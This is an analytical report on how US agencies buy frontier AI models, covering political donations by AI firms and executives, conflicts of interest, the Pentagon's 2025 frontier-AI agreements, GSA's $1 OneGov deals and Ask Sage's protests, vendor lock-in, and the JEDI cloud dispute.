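Inaugural committees, which pay for the celebrations when a president takes office, cannot accept foreign money but face no other restrictions on donations, according to the FEC's *Presidential transition and inauguration expenses* (2021). They must report their donors within 90 days after the ceremony. Contractors have donated to these committees for years. Microsoft and AT&T both had federal contracts worth millions of dollars when they gave to Barack Obama's second inauguration, according to Roll Call's *Inaugural Funds Raise Questions* (2013). Robert Weissman of the watchdog group Public Citizen said that such a gift was not a bribe, but that donors "do expect to get their calls returned faster".

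Under the FEC's guidance, the ban on political contributions by federal contractors applies only if the basic contract is with the United States. A developer that sells only through a reseller such as Carahsoft, and has no federal contract of its own, therefore seems free to fund a super PAC even if every agency uses its model. The guidance does not mention resellers, so this is an inference. The ban also depends on payment from money that Congress has appropriated, so it is unclear whether it covers a company that gives its model to agencies for free.

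Corporate structure can have the same effect. Chevron gave $2.5 million to a Republican super PAC in 2012, and the FEC dismissed a complaint about the donation because a subsidiary, not the parent company, held the federal contracts. AI companies also contract through subsidiaries, as OpenAI did when it signed its 2025 Pentagon agreement through OpenAI Public Sector.

Enforcement is weak even where the ban clearly applies. The Campaign Legal Center's *Over 1 Million Illegal Contractor Contributions Refunded After CLC Complaints* says that FEC staff do not check whether a super PAC's donors have federal contracts, so outside groups have to find violations. When the Center complained about a $250,000 contribution from a medical staffing company, the commissioners split 3–3 and, against their own lawyers' advice, dismissed the case, according to its *FEC Shrugs Off Illegal $250,000 Federal Contractor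 Contribution*.

From spring 2025 the commission could not penalise anyone because it had too few members to vote. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was expected to confirm two new commissioners on 7 December 2026, a month after the midterm elections. Their confirmation would let the commission vote again.

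### Gifts from AI companies and their leaders

In September 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Donald Trump. This was the largest AI-related gift to Trump's political operation. News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* reports that it made up almost a quarter of what the group raised between 1 July and 22 December. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, attributes the gift to Brockman and his wife Anna together. It also found that 96 per cent of MAGA Inc.'s money came from donors who gave at least $1 million.

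The contractor ban does not apply to Brockman if the money was his own, and nothing in the filings suggests otherwise. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* reports that he told WIRED he was trying to influence AI policy, not taking a party's side. His largest earlier political gift was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. That record is consistent with his explanation, but also with an executive who began giving more when his company had more to gain from the government.

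The Pentagon and GSA had both taken on OpenAI as a supplier by August 2025, so the donation could have influenced those decisions only if someone had promised it beforehand. The donation did come before OpenAI's 2026 agreement with GSA, but Anthropic got similar terms that year despite its dispute with the Pentagon, so OpenAI's terms are weak evidence that the donation helped the company.

Inaugural gifts are even weaker evidence of any one company's political ties, because so many large companies gave. Filings for Trump's 2025 inauguration list $1 million each from Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and $1 million from Sam Altman personally. The committee raised about $239 million. A vendor that gave the same amount as its competitors probably gained little advantage over them, though it may have feared being the only one that didn't give.

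AI companies and investors have also spent on opposing sides of the 2026 elections. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation of AI, as part of a $100 million campaign (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). The Brockmans also gave it $25 million. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz can own large stakes in government vendors without being contractors themselves, so the ban does not apply to them.

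In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million of its own money to Public First Action, a non-profit group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic had federal contracts, and a federal contractor can pay for advocacy on an issue but not for campaigning in federal elections, so whether such a gift is legal depends on its purpose. Anthropic said the gift would support AI policies and public education about AI, which would be lawful. The group also has links to super PACs that back candidates, so clear accounts of how it spent the money would be useful.

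Meta concentrated its political spending on state elections, where the federal contractor ban does not apply. That February, The New York Times reported that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on them.

Much of this money is probably aimed at AI regulation, which matters more to these companies than any single contract. But the same donation can also help a company win contracts. If a company has spent heavily to elect an official's allies, the official can know who paid even if the company never mentions a contract.

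An agency can do little about lawful political gifts when it screens a company. A 2011 law bars the Pentagon from making companies disclose their political contributions as a condition of bidding. Its supporters argued that officials who saw the donations might use them to reward friends and punish opponents. That fear is reasonable, but the law doesn't stop officials from learning about the largest gifts, which are public and reported in the news.

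### Elon Musk as adviser and vendor

Elon Musk was a donor, a government adviser and the owner of an AI vendor within the same year. He spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, according to campaign filings. From January to May 2025 he was a special government employee and the public face of DOGE, a White House effort to cut spending and staff. DOGE reviewed agencies' contracts and gained access to many of their computer systems. Musk controlled the AI vendor xAI and SpaceX, a major federal contractor, the whole time.

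Section 208 barred Musk from taking part in decisions that would directly affect his companies. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said he would excuse himself if a conflict arose. This left Musk to identify his own conflicts, and his financial disclosure was confidential, so outsiders could not check his judgement. The rules on organisational conflicts did not cover his role, because they deal with companies that advise the government under contract, not with an owner who advises it himself.

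Another part of the FAR forbids contracting officers to knowingly award a contract to a business that a government employee owns or substantially controls. This applies to special government employees only if the contract arises directly from their government work, they are in a position to influence the award, or there is another conflict of interest. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned SpaceX rocket launches worth an estimated $5.9 billion. Musk controlled SpaceX and was a special government employee, so the legality of the award depended largely on how much influence he had over it. SpaceX had the strongest launch record of any bidder and two competitors also won work, so it would probably have won without his influence. An agency would find it much harder to show the same for a company selling a new chatbot.

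Reuters reported in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Musk's DOGE team was expanding the use of xAI's Grok in the government and had encouraged officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use it. The department replied that DOGE had not pushed employees to use any particular tool. If the report was right, the conflict of interest would have arisen before any purchase, because an agency can end up buying a tool that its staff got used to when it was free. Rules that focus on contract awards are likely to miss this kind of conflict.

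Musk left the government on 30 May and was quarrelling publicly with Trump within a week. He nevertheless gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. on 27 June, and the Pentagon selected xAI in mid-July. The quarrel and the donation came so close together that it is hard to say whether Musk's political ties were helping or hurting xAI by then. His departure had also ended the FAR's restriction on his companies, with no waiting period.

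### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab and formerly OpenAI's research chief. Three more joined in June 2026, including Cloudflare's chief technology officer, according to The Next Web.

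Section 208 applies to reserve officers while they are serving, so Weil could not lawfully have helped the Army choose OpenAI, his employer. But the Army recruited the executives as senior advisers on adopting technology, and much of their advice, like Sacks's work on the AI Action Plan, may be too general for the law to cover. An executive who persuades generals that every unit needs a chatbot could help his company without taking part in any contract decision.

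The organisational conflict rules leave the same gap. If the Army paid OpenAI to write a work statement, the rules might bar OpenAI from supplying the product. If an OpenAI executive serving as an Army officer gives the same advice, the rules probably do not restrict the company, because the Army commissioned the executive and did not hire OpenAI.

MeriTalk reported that the Democracy Defenders Fund asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the first four appointments, noting that the executives had kept their jobs in industry. An Army spokesman had already told Breaking Defense (2025) that the Army would try to prevent conflicts between the new officers' duties and their companies. That aim is sensible, but outsiders can judge whether the Army met it only if the Army publishes what each officer must stay out of.

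The Army argues that it needs the unit's members because they know the technology from working on it. Someone who left the industry two years ago may already be out of date. Part-time commissions also let the Army get advice from people who would never take a full-time government salary. The FAR accepts a similar argument for companies. It lets a firm that helped develop a system also produce it, because the firm's head start is "an unavoidable one that is not considered unfair".

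This defence justifies asking vendors for advice, but it is a weaker reason for giving a few of their executives private access to the generals, because other vendors cannot correct advice they never hear. The FAR already has a better model, which lets companies help refine an agency's specifications as industry representatives under officials' supervision. The Army could follow it by inviting competing companies to respond to any advice that might lead to a purchase. It would still get the executives' knowledge and would also learn where their competitors disagree.

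## Choosing between competition and a direct deal

After checking its officials and the likely vendors, an agency must decide whether to let every company make an offer or to deal with one directly. Favouring a company is easiest when no other company may bid. US law therefore makes competition the default and requires a written reason for limiting it. But the Pentagon and GSA made their best-known AI deals of 2025 through procedures that did not require a written reason.

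### What the Competition in Contracting Act requires

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 tells agencies to use full and open competition, which means that every responsible source may make an offer. A source is responsible if it has the money, capacity and record of integrity to do the work. An agency may limit or skip competition in seven situations:

1. Only one responsible source can meet the need.
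2. The need is so urgent that delay would seriously injure the government.
3. The agency must keep a supplier available for a national emergency, or needs a particular research capability or expert.
4. An international agreement dictates the source.
5. A statute authorises or requires a purchase from a particular source.
6. An open competition would reveal needs that national security requires the agency to keep secret.
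7. The head of the agency decides that competition is against the public interest, and tells Congress at least 30 days before the award.

The one-source exception is hard to use for a first purchase of a frontier model, because the agency would have to explain why no other developer could meet its needs. It may be easier to use for later contracts. For major systems and highly specialised equipment, the Act lets an agency treat the original supplier as the only source if a change would cause unacceptable delay or duplicate costs that competition would not recover. A chatbot may not count as highly specialised equipment, but an agency that depends on one model will be tempted to use the same reasoning. An agency that lets switching become expensive could give itself a legal argument for not competing the contract again.

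For most of these exceptions, the contracting officer must write a justification. The officer must name the exception, explain why it applies, describe the search for other suppliers, say why the price is fair and certify that the document is accurate. The higher the contract's value, the more senior the official who must approve it. Neither poor planning nor expiring funds is an acceptable reason to avoid competition. The agency normally publishes the justification within 14 days of the award, so a competitor who suspects favouritism can check specific claims, such as that only one model can handle a certain kind of document. The public-interest exception is the most flexible for a leader who wants a particular vendor, but the agency head must sign the decision personally.

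The Act also treats purchases through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule as competitive if the catalogue is open to all responsible sources and orders give the government the lowest overall cost. An agency can therefore buy from one catalogue vendor without a full tender and still comply with the Act.

### Four routes to the same model

The table compares the main ways for a US agency to get a frontier model.

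| Route | Speed | Who can compete | What the public sees | Who can protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open tender | Slowest, sometimes two years | Every responsible company | The request for offers, the award and any justification for limiting competition | Companies that bid or could have bid |
| Order from GSA's catalogue | Days to months | Catalogue vendors, though a small order can go straight to one | Catalogue prices and basic data on orders | Catalogue vendors that could have filled the order |
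| New price on a reseller's catalogue contract | Days to weeks | Nobody, because GSA and the reseller agree the change | The new price and often a press release | Almost nobody |
| Other transaction agreement | Weeks to months | Whoever answers the agency's call, if it makes one | The call and the value, but rarely the terms | Companies disputing the agency's right to use this route; other complaints face uncertain jurisdiction |

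Government policy has moved buyers away from open tenders. According to GAO, changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation in 2025 generally require agencies to use GSA's catalogue and other government-wide contracts in certain circumstances. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made other transaction agreements the default for the Pentagon's main type of software programme. The next month, the president told the department to prefer them more widely.

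GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the Pentagon spent more than $18 billion through such agreements in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. The agreements let the Pentagon and a company negotiate from a "blank sheet of paper", which attracts companies that would refuse the government's usual accounting and intellectual-property terms. GAO also warns that the agreements can reduce accountability and transparency.

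The effect on later competition probably matters more than the speed. If a company wins a competition to build a prototype and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may give it the production work without another competition, so a small competition can be the only one before a very large contract. The Army, for example, gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then scaled the programme back. GAO found that the Pentagon does not track which of its standard production contracts grew out of prototypes, so outsiders would struggle to learn how often this happens.

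### The Pentagon's agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) invited competition before it chose its four frontier-model suppliers. Its *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area* asked companies to submit five-minute video pitches from 1 May 2025 and defined a frontier model by its performance on public benchmarks. CDAO planned to spend about $50 million that fiscal year across several contracts. Companies whose products already ran on government networks might get preference.

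OpenAI won the first agreement on 16 June, 46 days after the call opened. *OpenAI Wins $200 Million Deal to Supply AI Tools to Defense Department* reported that the office had received 12 offers. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, an official said that more partners would follow within weeks. On 14 July, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling. All four awards were prototype other transaction agreements, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*.

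The awards probably came from the May call, since the subject and dates match. HigherGov's contract database entry for OpenAI, *HQ08832590012*, also lists the agreement as competed through a "program solicitation", but it does not name the call or give the number of bidders.

The Pentagon committed much less money than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's agreement started with $1,999,998, or 1 per cent of the ceiling. By March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, but had committed no more money. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) pointed out that the full $800 million for the four companies depended on options that the Pentagon might never use. For a vendor, the endorsement and the chance of winning production work without competition were probably worth more than the initial payment. OpenAI told DefenseScoop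 that the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement".

How xAI joined the group is less clear. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth about the award. Her letter, summarised in her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025), quotes a former Pentagon contracting official who said that the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" when the Pentagon office had been considering other companies for months. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Elon Musk while he worked for the government, and whether DOGE had reviewed it. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* reports that the Pentagon would say only that it replies to members of Congress directly, and that xAI did not respond to questions.

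The remark comes from one unnamed official who had left the department and may not have seen the last weeks of the selection. A late arrival could also be innocent, since the office accepted pitches on a rolling basis and a company could enter months after its competitors had started talking to officials. xAI's models also scored near the top of public benchmarks in mid-2025, so they met the call's definition of a frontier model.

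Other facts look worse for the Pentagon. Musk was still a government adviser when the call opened. Days before the award, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. A cautious buyer would probably have delayed the deal to find out why. But Musk had recently fallen out with Trump, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* noted, so a political favour may no longer have been on offer. The date of xAI's pitch and the evaluators' notes on it would be better evidence than any of these facts.

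Even finding the agreement takes some work. In September 2025 DefenseScoop reported that no public contracting records of the four deals had appeared online. But in July the Pentagon's daily announcements had listed a $200 million agreement with AIQ Phase LLC, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*. Ithildin, a website that does not name its writers, identifies AIQ Phase as xAI's contracting company, and the registration codes it gives for the company match those on the award. Contracting through such a company is common, but a journalist who searched the announcements for "xAI" would have missed this agreement.

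Making four awards gave the Pentagon some protection against depending on one supplier. It also made a favoured company easier to include, because officials did not have to show that xAI was better than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. None of those three visibly lost anything when xAI joined, so none had much reason to complain. Unsuccessful bidders would have had more reason, but they may not have known how their offers compared.

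### AI for a dollar

A few weeks later, GSA took a different approach and offered agencies a year or more of access to leading models for $1 or less under OneGov. The current prices in the table come from GSA's *Buy SI* page, last updated on 25 November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI.

| Product | Deal announced | Original price per agency | Price in late November 2026 |
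|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | August 2025 | $1 | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Claude | August 2025 | $1 | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Gemini | August 2025 | $0.47 | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| Grok | September 2025 | $0.42 | $0.42 until March 2027 |

GSA made a separate deal with each developer instead of holding a competition to choose among these models, so it never had to rank them. For ChatGPT and Claude, it changed the price list in the reseller Carahsoft's catalogue contract, which covers products from more than 300 companies. ChatGPT had been on that contract since June 2024 and Claude since July 2025.

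The Grok deal followed reported White House pressure on GSA to add the model. Its 18-month term was the longest of any OneGov AI agreement at that point. xAI also promised to provide engineers to help agencies install Grok, according to GSA (2025). Musk thanked "President Trump and his administration" in the announcement. The terms were generous to the agencies, so the public had little reason to object to the price. The possible favour to xAI was access to federal staff, which the price does not reflect.

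By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). GSA credits the AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings. That is about $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees GSA says gained access, close to the commercial price of a year's subscription. GSA may have calculated the savings from list prices for everyone with access. If so, the figure is too high, because agencies would not have bought a full-price subscription for every employee.

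### Ask Sage's protests

On 15 August 2025 a smaller vendor, Ask Sage, asked the GAO to stop the ChatGPT and Claude offers. Ask Sage sells a platform that gives government staff access to models from several developers. It already powered an Army workspace that CDAO was offering to military commands, so it stood to lose business. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, had been the Air Force's chief software officer.

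Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) sets out the company's arguments:

- GSA had broken the rules on commercial pricing, which Ask Sage said require prices based on a catalogue or the market.
- The offers avoided competition and would lock agencies in, because nobody had said what the second and later years would cost.
- The products lacked security approvals that many agencies need, including authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services.
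- GSA had bought through a reseller, although OneGov was supposed to favour direct deals with developers.

Chaillan also said that the $1 covered only the chat interface and agencies would pay regular fees for secure versions of the models. Ask Sage soon filed a third protest on much the same grounds, this time against the 47-cent Gemini offer, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

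GSA answered that the $1 offer was a change to an existing contract, and that the GAO does not review how agencies administer contracts already awarded. The GAO agreed and dismissed the ChatGPT protest on 18 December (*Ask Sage, Inc*, 2025), so GSA did not have to defend the price. The decision on the Claude protest, also called *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), is nearly identical.

After GSA replied, Ask Sage also argued that the change went beyond the scope of the original contract. The GAO will review such a change because the agency should have opened the extra work to competition. But only an actual or prospective bidder for that contract may raise the point, and Ask Sage was one of Carahsoft's suppliers. Ask Sage responded that its products were sold under the same contract as OpenAI's, so the two were direct competitors. The GAO said that a supplier's lost sales did not entitle it to raise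 the point.

This leaves almost nobody to bring such a case. The developers that compete with OpenAI often sell through resellers too, and would face the same objection. Another reseller might have standing, but it could ask for a similar offer and would have little reason to spend money on a protest. Chaillan called the result "circumventing proper competition and contract law through exploitative loopholes", according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). He was not neutral, since his company stood to lose sales, but the GAO did not decide whether he was right about the deals themselves.

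His arguments vary in strength. Pricing rules exist mainly to stop the government from overpaying, so it would be odd for them to forbid a very low price. Using a reseller went against GSA's stated strategy, but an agency may legally depart from its own strategy. The security complaint had some basis, since OpenAI was not on the FedRAMP marketplace at the time. However, GSA had issued its own "authority to use" ChatGPT Enterprise, according to Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*. The complaint about later prices is the most serious, because a low initial price benefits the agency only if it can still refuse a high price later.

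### What a nominal price does to the rules and to rivals

Many procurement rules apply only above a certain value. In August 2025 an agency could make a purchase of up to $10,000 without seeking competing quotes, and use simplified procedures for purchases up to $250,000. The limits rose to $15,000 and $350,000 that October. Above the lower limit, a buyer using GSA's catalogue normally has to look at several vendors.

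Bell (2025), in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*, puts the usual commercial price of such products at $20 to $35 per user per month. An agency of 10,000 people would therefore pay $2.4 million to $4.2 million a year, well above both limits. At $1, the same order would be among the agency's smallest purchases. The rules also count the price of any optional later years in a contract, but a one-year offer with no agreed renewal price adds nothing to the total.

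Catalogue orders must give the government the lowest overall cost, which raises a similar problem. A $1 deal is the cheapest option over one year, but it might not be if "overall" includes the following years and the expense of leaving the supplier. The Federal Acquisition Regulation also warns against "buying in", when a company bids below cost and expects to recover the loss through overpriced follow-on work. Buying in is not itself illegal, but contracting officers are supposed to prevent the company from recovering its losses that way, for example by agreeing prices for later years at the start.

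A nominal price does the most damage to companies that sell access to several developers' models through one platform. These companies pay developers for the text their customers send and receive, then charge extra for the interface, security controls and choice of models. OpenAI can sell its own chat interface for $1 and absorb the loss, but a platform that matched the price would still owe OpenAI and the other developers for every customer's use. Economists call this a margin squeeze. Antitrust law would probably give the platform little help, because the Supreme Court made such claims very hard to win in *linkLine* (2009).

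Platforms that offer several models, such as Ask Sage, make it easier for an agency to leave any one developer, because staff can keep the interface they know when the model behind it changes. An agency has no duty to keep Ask Sage in business, and buyers usually hope competition will lower prices. But if below-cost offers drive these platforms out of the market, agencies lose one of their better protections against later price rises.

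The government was also competing with Ask Sage. GSA's USAi platform was free at first. According to Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil for its whole workforce a month after BigBear.ai, a defence contractor, announced that it was buying Ask Sage. Hunterbrook has links to investors who may profit from bad news about the companies it covers. Still, the timing is a reason not to blame the $1 deals for all of Ask Sage's later difficulties.

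### From $1 to paying for use

The ChatGPT offer ended on 30 September 2026 regardless of when an agency joined, according to Carahsoft's *OpenAI Federal Government Purchase Guide*. An agency that signed up that June got less than four months under the offer. Weeks before the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers expired, GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about what would replace them.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, had warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". She thought agencies could still move their systems to another product, but that staff would resist giving up a tool they had organised their work around. She said she "would weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account.

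The renewals were better than this warning implied. In September, GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI that halved the price of tokens and had no access fee or minimum order. Anthropic followed with a 40 per cent discount, while Google kept its 47-cent price through two extensions. Having several sellers probably helped GSA, since OpenAI would have struggled to demand a large commitment while Gemini cost less than a dollar.

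It is too early, however, to say that agencies escaped lock-in. A percentage discount limits the bill only if the underlying price stays under control, and GSA warns that usage costs can grow quickly. The harder test will come when the OpenAI and Anthropic discounts end in the winter of 2028–29, after staff have used the products for more than three years. Until then, an agency that looks only at this year's bill has a strong reason to choose Gemini or Grok, even if another model does the work better.

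### An invented example

Suppose an agency with 10,000 staff is choosing between two vendors. The example is invented, though the prices fall within Bell's commercial range. Vendor A charges $1 for the first year and then $32 per user per month. Vendor B charges $20 per user per month, or $2.4 million a year, fixed for three years.

Leaving A after the first year would cost $3.2 million. Retraining each employee for four hours at $60 an hour would cost $2.4 million, and rebuilding 20 internal tools at $40,000 each would cost $800,000. The agency can cut the total to $1 million if it uses common file formats and keeps its tools independent of A's model from the start.

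| Choice | Year 1 | Years 2 and 3 | Switching | Three-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B throughout | $2.4m | $4.8m | None | $7.2m |
| A throughout | $1 | $7.68m | None | $7.68m |
| A, then B, with no preparation | $1 | $4.8m | $3.2m | $8.0m |
| A, then B, with preparation | $1 | $4.8m | $1.0m | $5.8m |

Staying with A costs $480,000 more than B over three years, although A looks $2.4 million cheaper in the first year. If the agency hasn't prepared to switch, it would stay with A anyway, because leaving would cost even more. Switching to B, which charges $20 per user per month, would save the agency money only if A charged more than about $33.

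The last row is the cheapest, so refusing the $1 offer would also be a mistake. At these prices, the agency should take A's cheap year if it can keep the cost of leaving below $2.4 million, which is what it would have paid B for that year. Preparing to leave helps even if the agency stays, because with a credible plan to switch for $1 million, it should not pay A more than about $24 per user per month.

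A trial can also show how many people need the product. If only 3,000 of the 10,000 staff use it regularly, the agency can buy 70 per cent fewer subscriptions in the second year. That saving could easily be larger than the difference between the two vendors' prices.

### Limiting lock-in without giving up trials

OMB's 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor. They should ensure that they can move data and models elsewhere, that the vendor will pass on the knowledge a successor needs, and that licence terms and prices are clear. When a contract ends, the agency should keep its rights to the data and products created under it. The memorandum also bars vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's consent, which stops the current supplier from gaining an advantage that competitors cannot match.

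These measures suit purchases that start with a stated need and a request for offers, but the $1 deals started with an offer from the vendor. The deals also came several weeks too early for M-25-22, which applies to requests for offers issued from about the start of October 2025 and to later renewals. GSA nevertheless cites the memorandum in support of OneGov. Portability is also limited. An agency can export its files and saved conversations, but instructions that staff have refined for one model may work less well on another, and a contract cannot transfer staff habits.

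Buying from several vendors at once avoids some of these problems. In 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies, which it said would prevent "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* notes that Anthropic was not among the companies approved for the department's classified systems by 1 May. A buyer with several suppliers can more easily replace one, whether because of a bad product or a political quarrel.

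The best argument for cheap trials is that agencies cannot learn much about a model from a sales presentation. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said that agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". After a long tender, an agency might also buy a model that its developer has already replaced. Stanton has invited other AI companies to propose OneGov deals, and Konkel (2026) reported one that October in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*. The seller, a Maryland firm, is not connected to the USAi platform, despite the similar name.

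An open invitation is a limited safeguard because GSA still decides which proposals to accept and how much publicity to give them. It would help if GSA published the entry conditions and offered a trial of the same length to any company that met the security and testing requirements. GSA could also require vendors to state their prices for the second and third years before the trial begins. Outsiders could then see whether a politically connected company had received better terms than others, or whether a company critical of the government had received worse ones.

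Price is the remaining obstacle, since a start-up cannot afford to serve a large department for $1. A partial solution is to pay companies from the start, as the Pentagon did when it initially committed about $2 million each to OpenAI and AIQ Phase. GSA could likewise pay every company in a trial the same modest fee. This would cost more than $1, but agencies would be comparing products rather than how much money each developer was willing to lose.

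## Handling instructions from political leaders

Whichever route an agency takes, its political leaders may tell it what to buy, and they are often entitled to. A president can order agencies to use more AI or to avoid Chinese models, and officials who ignored the order would be putting their own preferences above those of an elected government. But a leader can use the same authority to decide which company wins a particular contract. An agency must pick the winner by the criteria it announced, which do not include the president's opinion of a company's founder.

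### A test for improper steering

Four questions help to tell a purchasing policy from the steering of a single award.

1. Is the instruction general, or is it about one firm? A rule that every model must keep government data in the United States applies to all vendors. An order to buy Grok helps one of them.
2. Is it in writing? A written instruction has an author and a date that an auditor can check. People are also slower to write down a request that they would not want to defend.
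3. Does a stated requirement support it? The agency should be able to point to a need that it described before anyone knew which vendor would benefit.
4. Did it override a technical finding? An instruction is suspect if the agency's own experts had reached the opposite conclusion or were still testing the product.

No single answer is decisive. An order to stop using a chatbot that leaks agency files concerns only one firm, but a requirement and a technical finding both support it. An instruction worded generally can also favour one firm. A rule that models must search posts on X in real time would apply to every company but would mostly benefit xAI, which has the same owner as X. The fourth question usually deserves the most weight, because experts' notes often predate the instruction and show what the agency would have done without it.

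An improper instruction may also have no effect, because officials may ignore it or may already have been about to do the same thing. A claim that a leader tried to steer an award therefore needs separate evidence from a claim that the attempt worked. In the best-known American case, the evidence on these two points is very different.

### JEDI and the president's remarks about Amazon

In July 2018 the Pentagon requested bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, under which one company would supply cloud computing across the department. The contract was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Oracle and IBM did not meet the minimum criteria, which left Amazon and Microsoft.

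President Trump often criticised Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post. In July 2019 he said that he was getting "tremendous complaints" from other companies about the Pentagon's cloud-computing contract and would look at it closely. The Pentagon chose Microsoft on 25 October. Four days later Guy Snodgrass, a former speechwriter to Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, published a book about his time at the Pentagon. He wrote that Trump had phoned Mattis in the summer of 2018 and told him to "screw Amazon" out of the chance to bid. In Snodgrass's account, Mattis refused and told his staff that the Pentagon would handle the purchase "by the book".

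If Trump gave that instruction, it was improper because it concerned one firm, he gave it by telephone, no requirement supported it, and it would have excluded a company that later met the minimum criteria.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) examined the call and the award. Mattis told investigators that he could not confirm the call. He did not recall Trump saying that Amazon should lose, though "it could have happened", and he called the book "full of inaccuracies". Snodgrass stood by his account that Mattis had described the call at a meeting. Investigators interviewed five of the six people he said were there, and none recalled such a discussion. But a Pentagon lawyer told four of them not to answer when investigators asked directly whether Mattis had quoted Trump.

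The lawyer was asserting the "presidential communications privilege", which lets a president keep conversations with advisers confidential. Pentagon lawyers raised it in seven of the 25 interviews about White House influence, even when the question was whether certain meetings had taken place. In February 2020 the White House offered written answers but would not commit to how many questions it would allow, so the DoD Office of Inspector General declined. Mattis had already given his interview when the lawyers stepped in, but Mark Esper, who was defence secretary when Microsoft won, had not. The office therefore could not determine what the White House had said to the Pentagon's leaders.

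The evidence about the award itself is better. Investigators interviewed the officials who scored the offers and chose Microsoft, and none reported pressure for or against either company. The White House did not know who most of these officials were. When David Norquist, the deputy secretary, told the White House on 25 October that an award was coming, he did not yet know the winner.

This evidence makes it unlikely that the evaluators received a secret order. It is weaker evidence that the president's public remarks had no influence, because the evaluators could read those in the news. They told investigators that the remarks had not affected the outcome, but people are poor judges of what influences them. The inspector general did not assess whether Microsoft had made the better offer, so the investigation could not show whether the scores were right.

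Esper's role is harder to classify. After taking office in July 2019, he held five briefings on JEDI, and The Washington Post reported that the White House had told him to re-examine the contract. Esper said the decision was his alone, but the lawyer would not let him say whether Trump had asked for the review. Even if Trump did, wanting a review of a disputed contract is different from wanting a particular result. Members of Congress from both parties had complained about JEDI, some with good reason. The inspector general found that one official who worked on the project early on had broken ethics rules while arranging to return to a job at Amazon.

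The briefing papers contained nothing from the bidders' proposals and no requests for Esper to make a decision. On 7 October he recused himself because his son worked for IBM. Norquist then considered seven options for the contract and left it unchanged. No document shows that the review helped Microsoft, regardless of who wanted it.

### The court cases and the end of JEDI

Amazon sued, accusing Trump of "public and behind-the-scenes attacks" meant to harm Bezos, "his perceived political enemy", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2020). The Pentagon said the inspector general's findings confirmed that it had run the purchase "fairly and in accordance with law", according to Federal News Network. But Senator Grassley's office, in *New allegations regarding DoD OIG JEDI review* (2021), called it odd that investigators had found ethical misconduct by individual officials and still judged the process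 generally sound.

In February 2020 the Court of Federal Claims stopped work on the contract. The judge thought Amazon was likely to show that the Pentagon had wrongly assessed one part of Microsoft's offer. This gives Amazon some support, though a single mistake in a very large evaluation is as likely to come from haste as from bias. The Pentagon reevaluated the offers and chose Microsoft again that September.

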